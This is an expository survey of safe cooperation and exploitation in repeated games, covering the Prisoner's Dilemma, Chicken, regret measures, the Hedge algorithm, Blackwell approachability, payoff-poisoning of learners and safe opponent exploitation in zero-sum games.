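# Safe Cooperation Between Learning Agents: Convex and Conservative Methods Against Exploitation

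## Repeated games, learning opponents and the risk of cooperating

Game theory studies decisions whose results depend on what others decide, and multi-agent learning studies programs that improve such decisions through experience. Both fields have long faced the problem that an agent can often earn more by cooperating than by competing, but cooperating also exposes it to loss if the other side does not reciprocate. The agent's designer rarely controls the other side. *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation* (Roman, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car, which may meet a human driver or a car from another company. Research on safe cooperation looks for learning methods that limit the loss and still collect most of the gains.

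### Two games and their equilibria

The standard setting is a repeated game. Two players face the same small game, the stage game, round after round. They choose their actions simultaneously, and each tries to earn a high average payoff over all the rounds. Two stage games are enough to show most of the difficulties. The Prisoner's Dilemma has these payoffs in the version that Roman and colleagues use, with the row player's payoff first in each cell:

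| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3/4, 3/4 | 0, 1 |
| **Defect** | 1, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |

Defecting pays more than cooperating whatever the other player does (1 against 3/4, or 1/4 against 0), yet both players earn more if both cooperate. In Chicken, named after drivers who race towards each other, each player either yields or dares. DiGiovanni and Tewari (2021), in *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*, use these payoffs:

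| | Yield | Dare |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 1 |
| **Dare** | 1, 0.25 | 0, 0 |

Here the better action depends on the other player: dare against a player who yields, yield against one who dares.

A player can randomize using a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action. A best response is a strategy with the highest expected payoff against a given strategy of the other player. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone. The Prisoner's Dilemma has exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which both players defect and each earns 1/4. Chicken has three. In two of them, one player dares and the other yields. In the third, each player yields with probability 1/3 and earns 1/3 on average.

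In a repeated game, a player can make its action depend on what has happened so far. The best-known example is the strategy tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous action. Two tit-for-tat players in the Prisoner's Dilemma each earn 3/4 every round, and in the infinitely repeated game neither can raise its long-run average by switching to another strategy. So cooperation can be an equilibrium of the repeated game even though it is not an equilibrium of the stage game.

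### The security value and its price

The security value, or maximin value, is the highest average payoff that an agent can guarantee whatever the other players do. Formally, it is the maximum, over the agent's mixed strategies, of the agent's minimum expected payoff over the other players' strategies.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player that cooperates with probability p expects a payoff of 1 − p/4 against a cooperator and (1 − p)/4 against a defector. The defector is always the worse case, and (1 − p)/4 is largest at p = 0, so the security value is 0.25 and only constant defection guarantees it. In Chicken, a player that yields with probability q expects 1 − q/2 against a player who yields and q/4 against one who dares. The worse case is q/4, which is largest at q = 1, so the security value is again 0.25, but the player must always yield to guarantee it. The safe action is therefore hostile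 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and submissive in Chicken, which is one reason a method that looks sensible in one game can fail in the other.

Suppose that an agent insists on an expected payoff of at least 0.25 in every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. It must always defect, since cooperating even one time in ten would lower its expected payoff against a defector to 0.225. If its partner was willing to cooperate for as long as the agent did, the agent receives 1 in the first round and 0.25 in each later round, when it could have received 0.75 in every round. Over a hundred rounds, it loses about 50.

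Learning alone does not solve this problem. When Roman and colleagues had two copies of a standard reinforcement-learning agent play a hundred rounds, each earned 25.01, almost exactly the payoff of permanent defection. But an agent that trusts too readily can earn less than it could have guaranteed itself. Roman and colleagues also trained an agent to assume that its own cooperation would bring cooperation in return. Against an adversary, it earned 9.89 in a hundred rounds, when steady defection would have guaranteed it 25. The adversary earned 70.34.

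### When the other agent learns

A natural way to learn in a repeated game is to estimate the other player's strategy from its past actions and play a best response to that estimate. Fictitious play, which dates from 1951, does this by counting how often the other player has chosen each action. The method suits an opponent whose behaviour is fixed, but is much less suitable when the opponent is also learning, because the player's current action then affects what the opponent does later.

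*If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* (Shoham, Powers and Grenager, 2006) illustrates the point with a game in which the row player chooses Up or Down and the column player chooses Left or Right. In any single round, the row player earns more by choosing Down, getting 2 instead of 1 against Left and 4 instead of 3 against Right. But a column player who sees Down every round learns to answer with Left, which leaves the row player with 2. By repeatedly choosing Up, the row player can teach the column player that Right is the best response. The row player then earns 3 instead of 2, and the column player earns 2 instead of 1. Researchers call the row player a leader because it commits to a strategy so that others adapt to it, and the column player a follower because it learns the best response to what others do.

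This makes performance hard to measure. Learning theorists usually judge a learner by its regret, the gap between a benchmark payoff and the payoff it obtained. When the benchmark is the payoff of the best single action against the opponent's recorded actions, as is common, the gap is called external regret. Suppose an agent cooperates with a tit-for-tat player for a hundred rounds and earns 75. The opponent also cooperated in every round, and defecting against those hundred recorded actions would have paid 100, so the agent's external regret is 25. But no agent could have earned 100 against this opponent, because tit-for-tat responds to defection by defecting in the next round. An agent that defected throughout would have received 1 in the first round and 1/4 in each of the other 99, a total of 25.75.

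Powers and Shoham concluded in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* that a learner held to this kind of benchmark has to defect even against tit-for-tat. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) start from the same difficulty in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, using a Prisoner's Dilemma with slightly different payoffs. Two players who both drive their external regret towards zero end up defecting and earn 0.2 a round, while two tit-for-tat players earn 0.6 but have an external regret that grows with every round.

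The mismatch also occurs outside the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a player whose last two actions were the same earns 1/2 for repeating that action and 1 for switching. If its last two actions differed, it earns 0 whatever it does. Repeating one action forever earns 1/2 a round. No other strategy does better on average, because whenever the player earns 1, its last two actions then differ and it earns 0 in the next round. Yet if the recorded rounds are held fixed, a different action would have earned 1 every time, so the player has an external regret of 1/2 a round even though it could not have done better.

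The usual fix is policy regret, which compares what the learner earned with what a fixed policy would have earned if the opponent had reacted to it. This comparison is easiest when the opponent has a limited memory. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) explains that an opponent that reacts only to the last m policies settles into a constant response once the learner has repeated one policy m times. Tit-for-tat reacts only to the last round, so policy regret correctly ranks steady cooperation, worth 0.75 against it, above steady defection, worth 0.25.

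Arora and colleagues also prove that low external regret implies low policy regret when both players use learning algorithms that change little in response to the last few moves. This does not ensure cooperation, because in the Prisoner's Dilemma two such learners have low regret on both measures and still end up defecting. Any repair is also limited unless it makes assumptions about the opponent. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, observe that existing approaches typically assume either stationary partners or partners who learn in a specific way, and that real applications are unlikely to satisfy these assumptions.

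### Exploitation and exploitability

A leader can exploit a follower that learns well. Suppose the column player in Chicken dares in every round. The row player's best response is to yield, which earns it 0.25, whereas daring back would give both players 0. A row player that learns best responses will therefore yield, and the column player will earn 1. Researchers call the column player's strategy a bully strategy.

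Whether the row player is exploited depends on what it could fairly expect. DiGiovanni and Tewari set a fair payoff in advance, such as the 0.625 that each player earns if they take turns daring. A learner is then exploited if another agent profits from a strategy that holds the learner below that payoff. An opponent that keeps the learner at 0.25 but earns little itself does not meet this definition. It may be broken or malicious, but it has no incentive to continue, and the learner has less strategic reason to deter it.

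Exploitability is a different quantity from exploitation. It is the most that any player could gain by changing only its own strategy, so it is zero at a Nash equilibrium. (Some papers, including *Easy as ABCs* (2024), add up the players' possible gains instead of taking the largest.) In Chicken, exploitability is zero when the column player dares and the row player yields, because that pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, yet it is also the clearest case of exploitation in the game. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation has an exploitability of 0.25, because either player could defect and earn 1 instead of 0.75, but neither player is exploiting the other.

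The two ideas are closer in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In these games, an equilibrium strategy guarantees its player the security value, and low exploitability means a small worst-case loss. Neither is true in general outside zero-sum games. In Chicken, for example, daring is part of an equilibrium but guarantees only a payoff of 0.

A guaranteed minimum does not prevent exploitation either. The bullied row player in Chicken receives exactly its security value. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a partner that defects in two rounds out of three against a steady cooperator averages about 0.92 and leaves the cooperator with 0.25, which is also exactly its security value. Roman and colleagues concede that their own method protects an agent against adversaries but not against a partner who leaves it slightly more than its security value and takes the rest.

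### Attainable payoffs as a convex set

Before we can say what a fair payoff might be, we need to know which payoffs the players can reach. On a graph with the row player's payoff on the horizontal axis and the column player's on the vertical, three of the four outcomes of Chicken, (0, 0), (1, 0.25) and (0.25, 1), are the corners of a triangle, and the fourth, (0.5, 0.5), lies inside it. By varying how often each outcome occurs over many rounds, the players can reach any point in the triangle as an average payoff, but no point outside it.

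The triangle is a convex set, meaning a set that contains every weighted average of its members, and so the whole line segment between any two of them. A single player's mixed strategies also form a convex set, because a weighted average of two mixed strategies is another mixed strategy. Convexity is useful because it makes any compromise between two attainable outcomes attainable too.

It does require coordination. If the players alternate between (1, 0.25) and (0.25, 1), or let a shared coin decide who dares, each averages 0.625. If they mix independently, the best equal payoff they can reach is about 0.52, because sometimes both dare and sometimes both yield.

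Neither player has reason to accept less than its security value, so bargaining concerns only the part of the triangle where both payoffs are at least 0.25. This part is a smaller triangle with corners (0.25, 0.25), (1, 0.25) and (0.25, 1). The folk theorems show that sufficiently patient players can sustain virtually any point in it as an equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game. That includes points very near the bully's corner, so equilibrium alone does not determine how to divide the gains. Dividing them requires a further standard, such as the egalitarian bargaining solution, which maximizes the smaller of the two players' gains over their security values. In Chicken, this solution gives (0.625, 0.625).

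### Conservative learning and three competing demands

The word "conservative" comes from work on a single learner facing an uncertain environment. *Conservative Bandits* (2016) considers a learner that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards, one of which is a familiar default. For example, a company testing new versions of its website might accept losing at most 10% of the revenue the existing version would have brought in. This limit applies at every moment, so the learner cannot take a large early loss in the hope of recovering it later. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends the idea to settings where the baseline is a whole policy, whose rewards depend on the situations it leads to.

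In a game the default has no fixed reward, because cooperating may earn 3/4 or nothing depending on the other player. The natural baseline is the security value, which a player can guarantee against any opponent. A learner is conservative if its payoff never falls more than a stated amount below a guaranteed baseline. Tit-for-tat happens to meet this condition in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It earns 0, which is 0.25 below the baseline, only when the opponent defects in the first round or switches from cooperating to defecting. The opponent must return to cooperation before it can switch again, and tit-for-tat earns 1 in the round when the opponent does. Tit-for-tat's running total therefore never drops more than 0.25 below the total that steady defection guarantees, however long the game lasts.

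The criteria that Powers and Shoham proposed for learning algorithms include a minimum payoff, near-optimal payoffs against a chosen class of opponents, and good results when the algorithm plays a copy of itself. In *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning*, Crandall and Goodrich (2008) likewise ask for security against antagonists and efficiency with partners who are inclined to cooperate. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) proves that a learner in a symmetric zero-sum game can limit its total loss to a constant while its gains against weak opponents grow in proportion to the number of rounds, but the players in such a game cannot both gain by cooperating.

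These criteria don't consider how an algorithm affects people's choice of what to deploy against it. In tournaments across many games, Powers and Shoham's algorithm earned more than its rivals against every opponent except its own copy, but it always gave way to a bully program, which therefore got the better outcome in games like Chicken. Anyone who expects to face that algorithm has a reason to deploy a bully. So besides securing a minimum payoff and achieving gains with willing partners, an agent should avoid rewarding those who take advantage of it.

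The demands conflict even in these small games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that never risks falling below 0.25 cannot make the opening move that a willing partner is waiting for. In Chicken, an agent that always plays the best response to a steady opponent will do well with generous partners, but it will also let the bully score 1 a round. To hold a committed bully to the fair 0.625, the agent would have to dare back in three rounds out of eight, and its own average would fall to about 0.16, below the 0.25 it could get by yielding.

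## Guaranteeing a minimum payoff against any opponent

An agent can secure a minimum payoff either by working out its maximin strategy and playing it in every round, or by using a learning algorithm whose external regret per round shrinks towards zero.

The maximin strategy gives the stronger guarantee, because its expected payoff never falls below the security value in any round. But it ignores the opponent's behaviour. In Chicken, it keeps earning 0.5 a round against an opponent who always yields, when daring would earn 1. A learner can discover that daring earns more against this opponent and still keep almost all of the protection.

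### The Hedge algorithm

Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, shows that a learner can earn nothing if it always chooses the action that would have earned the most so far. With two actions, an opponent who can predict the learner's choice can make that action earn 0 and the other earn 1 in every round. The better of the two actions would have earned at least 1/2 per round on average. The same strategy defeats every deterministic rule, so a learner needs to randomize.

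The standard solution is Hedge, also known as multiplicative weights. It starts with equal probabilities for all N actions. After each round it looks at the payoff u(i) that each action i would have earned, and updates the probabilities:

new p(i) = p(i) · exp(η·u(i)) / Σⱼ p(j) · exp(η·u(j))

The learning rate η controls how quickly the probabilities change. For payoffs between 0 and 1, *Learning and Collusion in Multi-unit Auctions* (2023) gives the usual upper bound of ln N/η + Tη/8 on external regret after T rounds.

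The proof tracks W, the sum of the actions' weights before they are normalized into probabilities. W starts at N. If the best single action would have earned G in total, its final weight is exp(ηG), so W ends at exp(ηG) or more. If the learner's expected payoff in a round is g, Hoeffding's lemma shows that W grows in that round by a factor of at most exp(ηg + η²/8). Comparing these lower and upper bounds on the final W and taking logarithms shows that ηG is at most ln N, plus η times the learner's total expected payoff, plus Tη²/8. Dividing by η gives the bound.

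A larger η reduces the first term of the bound and increases the second. The bound is smallest when η = √(8 ln N/T), which makes the two terms equal and gives a bound of √(T ln N/2). With two actions and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.024 and the bound is about 59 in total, or 0.006 a round.

The designer needs to know T in advance to set this rate. Chernov (2010), in *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi*, proves that a rate that declines over time achieves √(T ln N), or about 83 in the same example, without that knowledge. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) points out that no algorithm can improve on this growth in worst-case external regret by more than a constant factor.

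### From low external regret to the security value

Let v be the security value. The maximin strategy has an expected payoff of at least v in each round, whatever the opponent does, so over T rounds it would have earned at least vT in expectation against the opponent's recorded actions. This total is a weighted average of what each single action would have earned, so the best single action would also have earned at least vT. A learner with external regret R earns exactly R less than that best action, and therefore at least vT − R. If R/T shrinks to zero, the learner's average payoff is at least v in the long run.

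In Chicken, v is 0.25, so over 10,000 rounds Hedge has an expected average of at least 0.244 against any opponent. The bound of 59 also holds at every earlier round, because the term Tη/8 is smaller when fewer rounds have passed. Hedge is therefore conservative, in that its expected total never falls more than 59 below what the maximin strategy guarantees. Hedge risks that shortfall but can also earn much more than the maximin strategy. Against the opponent who always yields, Hedge earns at least 9,941 over the 10,000 rounds, while the maximin strategy earns 5,000.

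### Meeting several requirements at once

Besides a minimum payoff, a designer may want the agent to meet other requirements, for example to treat its partner fairly or to use some action only rarely. In 1956, David Blackwell worked out when a player can satisfy several such requirements at once. In his setting, each round produces a vector with one entry for each quantity the designer tracks. The designer chooses a target set of acceptable vectors, which must be convex and include its boundary. The target is approachable if the player has an algorithm that brings the average vector arbitrarily close to it over time, whatever the opponent does.

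An example in Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan (2010), *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent*, shows the reason for using averages. Two players each choose a number between 0 and 1, and the first player wants the numbers to be equal. It could match the other's number if it knew it, but no number chosen in advance will match every opponent. Over many rounds, the first player can instead copy the opponent's previous number. After T rounds, their averages differ by at most 1/T.

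Blackwell's theorem generalizes this. A target is approachable exactly when, for every mixed strategy of the opponent, the player has a reply whose expected payoff vector lies in the target. So the designer only has to check that such a reply exists when the opponent's strategy is known, even though the player won't know it in advance.

An equivalent condition leads directly to an algorithm. For every half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) that contains the target, the player must have a single mixed strategy that keeps the expected payoff vector inside the half-space whatever the opponent does. In each round, the algorithm finds the point of the target nearest to the average payoff vector so far and draws a boundary through that point, perpendicular to the line joining the two. It then plays the mixed strategy that keeps the next expected payoff vector on the target's side.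 *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* (Lee, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2026) shows that after T rounds the average is at most 2L/√T from the target, where L is the greatest possible length of a payoff vector.

Vanishing external regret is a special case of approachability. Each entry of the vector is how much more one action would have earned than the learner did, and the target is the set of vectors with no positive entries. A best response to a known strategy always produces such a vector, so the target is approachable. Abernethy and colleagues prove that, conversely, a suitable regret-minimizing algorithm can replace any approachability algorithm.

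In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose that the agent must average a payoff of at least 0.25 and cooperate exactly as often as its partner. If the partner cooperates with probability c, the agent can do the same, and both then expect 0.25 + c/2, which is at least 0.25. A suitable reply therefore exists for every c, so by the test the agent can meet both requirements in the long run. Tit-for-tat meets them because its count of cooperative moves never differs from its partner's by more than one.

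In Chicken, by contrast, no algorithm can guarantee the agent a payoff of 0.25 and also limit its opponent to the fair payoff of 0.625, because no reply to a committed bully achieves both.

### Hedge against tit-for-tat

An algorithm with low external regret learns to defect even against tit-for-tat, and Hedge does so quickly. Defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma always earns 0.25 more than cooperating, so Hedge shifts towards defection at the same speed against every partner. With the learning rate from the example above, its probability of cooperating falls from 50% to 36% after 100 rounds, and to less than 0.3% after 1,000.

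If the partner plays tit-for-tat, Hedge earns about 2,560 over 10,000 rounds, while steady cooperation would have earned 7,500. Yet Hedge's external regret is under 30, well within the bound. The adaptive regret that Loftin and Oliehoek use would reflect this loss because, like policy regret, it accounts for the partner's reactions.

Failure to cooperate may not be a fault when cooperation would harm others. Hartline discusses two sellers who could cooperate by both charging high prices, at their customers' expense. Learners with vanishing regret tend towards competitive prices, so a regulator might want to require sellers to use such learners.

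### Opponents who exploit learners

The bully strategy in Chicken works well against Hedge, which soon learns to yield. Over 10,000 rounds, the bully earns about 9,880 and Hedge earns about 2,470, slightly below its guaranteed minimum because it loses some payoff while learning.

The Stackelberg value is the most a leader can earn by committing to a mixed strategy when the follower plays a best response. In Chicken it is 1. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that an opponent can get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value per round against any learner with vanishing external regret, provided that none of the learner's actions is redundant in a technical sense. The opponent plays the leader's strategy in every round, adjusted slightly so that the desired reply is strictly the best one. A learner who kept choosing anything else would build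 up external regret.

Sometimes the opponent can get even more. Deng and colleagues give an example with three actions for the learner. The opponent chooses the row and its payoff comes first (0.01 stands for an arbitrarily small amount):

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent's Stackelberg value is 0. The opponent would like to play Bottom and have the learner respond with Right, but if it plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the opponent loses 2.

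The opponent can get around this by changing strategy halfway through the game. It plays Top for the first half, and the learner settles on Left. The opponent then switches to Bottom. Left's total soon drops below zero, while Right's stays at zero. Middle now earns 1 a round, but it lost 1 a round in the first half and needs the whole second half to recover. Hedge chooses based only on these totals, so it plays Right for almost all of the second half. The opponent earns 2 in each of those rounds, which averages to about 1 per round over the whole game.

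The learner earns about 0 per round, which is its security value. No single action would have done noticeably better over the whole game, so its external regret is also close to zero. But in the rounds when it played Right, Middle would have earned 1. Swap regret measures this kind of mistake by comparing what the learner earned with what it would have earned by consistently replacing each of its actions with another, such as Right with Middle. Here the swap regret is about half a point per round.

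Deng and colleagues prove that an opponent cannot average more than its Stackelberg value in the long run against a learner with vanishing swap regret. To show this, they group the rounds by the learner's action. Within each group, that action must be close to a best response to the opponent's average behaviour, or the learner could gain by switching to another action throughout the group. The Stackelberg value is by definition the most the opponent can earn when the learner plays a best response, so the opponent cannot beat it in any group. Designers can build such a learner from an ordinary one by running a separate copy for each action and combining the copies' recommendations.

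This protection can take a long time to take effect. Hartline gives a game in which the learner loses only a tiny amount by choosing the action its opponent prefers. If that amount is 0.01 and the opponent would gain 1, Hedge learns so slowly that the opponent averages about 0.26 over 10,000 rounds, although the opponent's Stackelberg value is 0. Vanishing swap regret also does not stop bullying in Chicken, where the bully earns exactly the Stackelberg value. It may even make it easier for an opponent to find the best strategy to commit to. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) describes a game in which an opponent can find this strategy reasonably quickly against any learner with vanishing swap regret, but needs a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of actions against Hedge and similar algorithms.

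Hedge is much safer in zero-sum games, where the opponent can take no more than the external regret. With two actions, this is at most 59 over 10,000 rounds. Guo and Mu (2023), in *The Optimal Strategy Against Hedge Algorithm in Repeated Games*, work out how to take as much of this as possible when each player has two actions. The opponent's best sequence of actions repeats in a fixed cycle, except for a short stretch at the end. It differs from always playing the best response to Hedge's current probabilities, because each action also changes Hedge's later probabilities.

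### Algorithms as menus of outcomes

Choosing a learning algorithm is therefore like making a commitment. Once the learner has chosen, the opponent can pick the long-run outcome it likes best among those the algorithm allows. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024), in *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, call the set of allowed outcomes the algorithm's menu. Each outcome records how often each pair of actions occurs, and the menu is a convex set.

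They use Blackwell's theorem to show that a convex set can be a menu exactly when, for every mixed strategy of the opponent, it contains an outcome in which the opponent plays that strategy and the learner plays some fixed reply. Any convex set that contains a menu can therefore also be a menu. To add an outcome, the designer gives the learner a schedule of moves that produces it. The opponent signals its choice of outcome through its opening moves, and both players then follow the schedule. If the opponent departs from it, the learner returns to its original algorithm for the rest of the game.

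This construction shows that requiring low external regret can lower a learner's payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every outcome on such a learner's menu has the learner defecting almost all the time. A self-interested opponent will therefore choose mutual defection, which gives both players 0.25. If the designer adds mutual cooperation to the menu, the same opponent will choose that instead, and both will get 0.75. Every outcome on the larger menu still gives the learner at least 0.25 in the long run. However, the learner has an external regret of 0.25 a round when it cooperates, and the method relies on the opponent understanding the menu.

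The larger menu can do worse against some opponents, such as those that would have cooperated even with a defector, giving the learner a payoff of 1 a round, but will choose mutual cooperation if the menu offers it. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues therefore use a weaker test, which an algorithm passes if no other algorithm does at least as well against every opponent and better against some. Hedge fails this test in some games. Algorithms with vanishing swap regret pass it, and they all have the same menu, even if they work differently. But infinitely many other menus also pass, so the test does not single out one best algorithm. In some settings, such as certain contracts between an employer and a worker, both sides do better if the learner uses an algorithm that its opponent can manipulate.

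A designer who has some idea of what the opponent wants can tailor the algorithm to that knowledge. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) shows how to construct a nearly optimal algorithm when the learner knows only a probability distribution over the opponent's payoffs.

### More complex games and several learners

Vanishing swap regret is enough to prevent manipulation in simple two-player games like those above, but not always in games where players have private information or make several moves in each round. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) identifies a stronger condition, profile swap regret, that prevents manipulation in a broad class of such games.

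Adding more learners causes a different problem. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, consider an online marketplace where sellers use pricing algorithms and the owner can study those algorithms and adjust the rules to extract more profit. Even if every seller's algorithm has vanishing swap regret, the owner may gain by manipulating them as a group. The sellers randomize independently in each round, but their actions can become correlated over time, for instance if they all charge a high price in even rounds and a low price in odd ones.

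Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that prevent this when all the sellers use them. In each round, the algorithms compute a Nash equilibrium of an auxiliary game, in which the owner's payoff reflects how far past play is from a target set of outcomes. In the target outcomes, the sellers play an equilibrium among themselves in response to a fixed strategy of the owner. After T rounds, average play is within √(2/T) of the target, or about 0.014 after 10,000 rounds. In an extended version of the algorithms, each seller's swap regret still vanishes if another seller stops using them.

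Computing an equilibrium in every round can be extremely slow in large games, and Collina and colleagues prove that this cannot be avoided in general. They construct a game in which the owner can bet on how much a learner would gain by switching to another action. The owner's best bet pays exactly the learners' exploitability, so the owner profits whenever the learners are not at an equilibrium. Algorithms that keep this profit close to zero must therefore find approximate equilibria, and no known method does that quickly in every game.

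### Corrupted payoffs

The guarantees so far also assume that the learner sees its payoffs correctly. *Single-Agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning* (Yao, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when an attacker can falsify the payoffs that one agent observes. The paper studies strongly monotone games, which have continuous actions and a single Nash equilibrium. One example is Cournot competition, in which firms decide how much to produce. Each agent sees only the payoff of the action it took, and the agents' learning algorithms would normally converge to the equilibrium.

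The attacker replaces the victim's true payoffs with false ones that peak at a different action. It chooses the false payoffs to match the true ones at the action the victim will end up taking. As the victim settles there, the attacker has to change the victim's observations less and less. By the end the reported payoffs are almost accurate, but the victim's action is still not its true best response. The other agents adapt to the victim's behaviour, so the whole group converges to the wrong point.

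An attacker needs less falsification against a victim that learns quickly, because the victim reaches the attacker's chosen action sooner. Against the fastest algorithms possible in this setting, the total falsification needed grows no faster than T^(5/6), where T is the length of the game, so a game ten times as long requires at most about seven times as much. Against an algorithm that converges at a fifth of that rate, a game ten times as long requires at most about nine times as much.

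Slower learning is also a defence. Yao and colleagues show that one leading algorithm, run at its fastest setting, still reaches the true equilibrium if total corruption grows more slowly than T^0.75. At the slower setting, the limit rises to T^0.95. Both limits are below the amounts of corruption the attack is known to require, so the exact trade-off between speed and robustness remains open.

Simulations of Cournot games with 10, 50 and 100 firms agreed with the theory. An attack on a single firm moved the whole market away from its equilibrium, although the shift was smaller with more firms. The fastest learners took the least effort to mislead. The attacker had to know the victim's true payoff function.

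Hedge is less vulnerable if it sees the payoffs of all its actions, including those it did not take. Let C be the sum, over all rounds, of the largest payoff error in each round. The errors can make the learner's own total look up to C too high and the best action's total up to C too low, so the true external regret is at most 2C above the usual bound. If C grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the learner still averages at least its security value in the long run. The attack on the Cournot firms avoids this limit because the victim never sees what its other actions would have earned, so the attacker only has to falsify the payoffs of the actions the victim takes.

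## Limiting risk to a budget or to past winnings

Hedge can fall short of its guaranteed minimum by a limited amount, but the agent's designer has little control over when this happens or what the agent gains in return. In another group of methods, the agent predicts what its opponent will do and departs from maximin play only as far as a permitted loss allows.

Most of this research concerns two-player zero-sum games such as poker, where a maximin strategy is also an equilibrium strategy.

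### A fixed risk in each round

A strategy's worst-case loss is the security value minus the strategy's expected payoff against the most damaging opponent. A strategy is ε-safe if this loss is at most ε. The ε-safe best response is the ε-safe strategy that has the highest expected payoff against the predicted opponent.

Take a variant of the game matching pennies. The agent and its opponent each choose Heads or Tails, and the agent wins 1 if they match and loses 1 if they don't. The opponent can also fold, which pays the agent 0.5. The agent chooses the row, and the table shows its payoffs:

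| | Heads | Tails | Fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| **Tails** | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The security value is 0, and the agent can guarantee it only by playing Heads and Tails equally often. Suppose the agent predicts that the opponent will play Heads 60% of the time and Tails and Fold 20% each. If the prediction is right, this maximin strategy earns 0.1 a round and always playing Heads earns 0.5, but always playing Heads would lose 1 a round if the opponent switched to Tails. With ε = 0.25, the agent can play Heads 62.5% of the time, which earns 0.2 a round if the prediction is right.

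A mixture of two ε-safe strategies is also ε-safe, so the set of ε-safe strategies is convex. Linear programming can find the best ε-safe strategy, with one constraint for each action the opponent might take.

No strategy avoids the trade-off between trusting a prediction and guarding against error. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) measures it in matching pennies without the option to fold. The agent puts weight λ on the best response to its prediction and the rest on the maximin strategy. If the opponent always plays the predicted side, the agent earns λ, which is 1 − λ less than the most it could have earned. If the opponent always plays the other side, the agent earns −λ, which is 1 + λ less than the most it could have earned. Any strategy that reduces the first shortfall must increase the second.

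The restricted Nash response fixes how much the agent trusts its model of the opponent, rather than how much the agent can lose. The agent assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays a best response to the agent's strategy. It then plays its part of an equilibrium of this modified game. At p = 0 this is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and at p = 1 it is a best response to the model. In the game above, the agent plays Heads half the time until p reaches 5/7, and then always plays Heads.

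Larger games have many useful strategies between these extremes. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) tested restricted responses in Leduc hold'em, a very small version of poker. Against one opponent, with a correct model and p = 0.5, the agent captured 46% of the available gain, and its worst-case loss was 6% of the full best response's.

A fixed risk in each round can still add up. An agent that accepts a worst-case loss of 0.25 in each of 1,000 rounds could lose 250 in total. To limit the total, it has to keep track of what it has already won.

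### Risking only what the opponent has given away

In *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) showed that an agent can sometimes exploit a weak opponent without risking an expected total below the security value. They had earlier conjectured that this was impossible, according to Jeary and Turrini (2023) in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*.

The agent offsets its risks with what it gains from gifts. A gift is a strategy of the opponent that is not a best response to some equilibrium strategy of the agent. By playing that equilibrium strategy against the gift, the agent earns more than the security value. Folding in the game above is a gift worth 0.5. Ordinary matching pennies has no gifts, however predictable the opponent is, because Heads and Tails do equally well against the maximin strategy.

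The agent must not treat lucky winnings as gifts. Suppose it plays two rounds against an opponent who knows its method. In the first round it plays Heads or Tails with equal probability, and the opponent doesn't fold, so it wins or loses 1. After a win, it risks its winnings by playing Heads for certain, and the opponent takes them back by playing Tails. After a loss, it returns to the maximin strategy and breaks even on average. Its expected total is 0 after a win and −1 after a loss, which averages to −0.5.

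Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule is to risk only what the agent has won in expectation. The risk budget k starts at 0. In each round, the agent plays the k-safe best response to its current model of the opponent. It then observes the opponent's action a and updates the budget:

new k = k + u(σ, a) − v

Here v is the security value and u(σ, a) is the average payoff of the agent's mixed strategy σ against the action a. The agent's own random draw doesn't affect the budget. Four rounds of the game with folding might go like this:

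| Round | Budget before | Agent's probability of Heads | Opponent's action | Change in budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | Fold | +0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 75% | Heads | +0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 100% | Tails | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | Heads | 0 |

In round 2, the agent might draw Tails and lose 1. The budget still rises by 0.5, because playing Heads 75% of the time earns 0.5 on average against an opponent who plays Heads.

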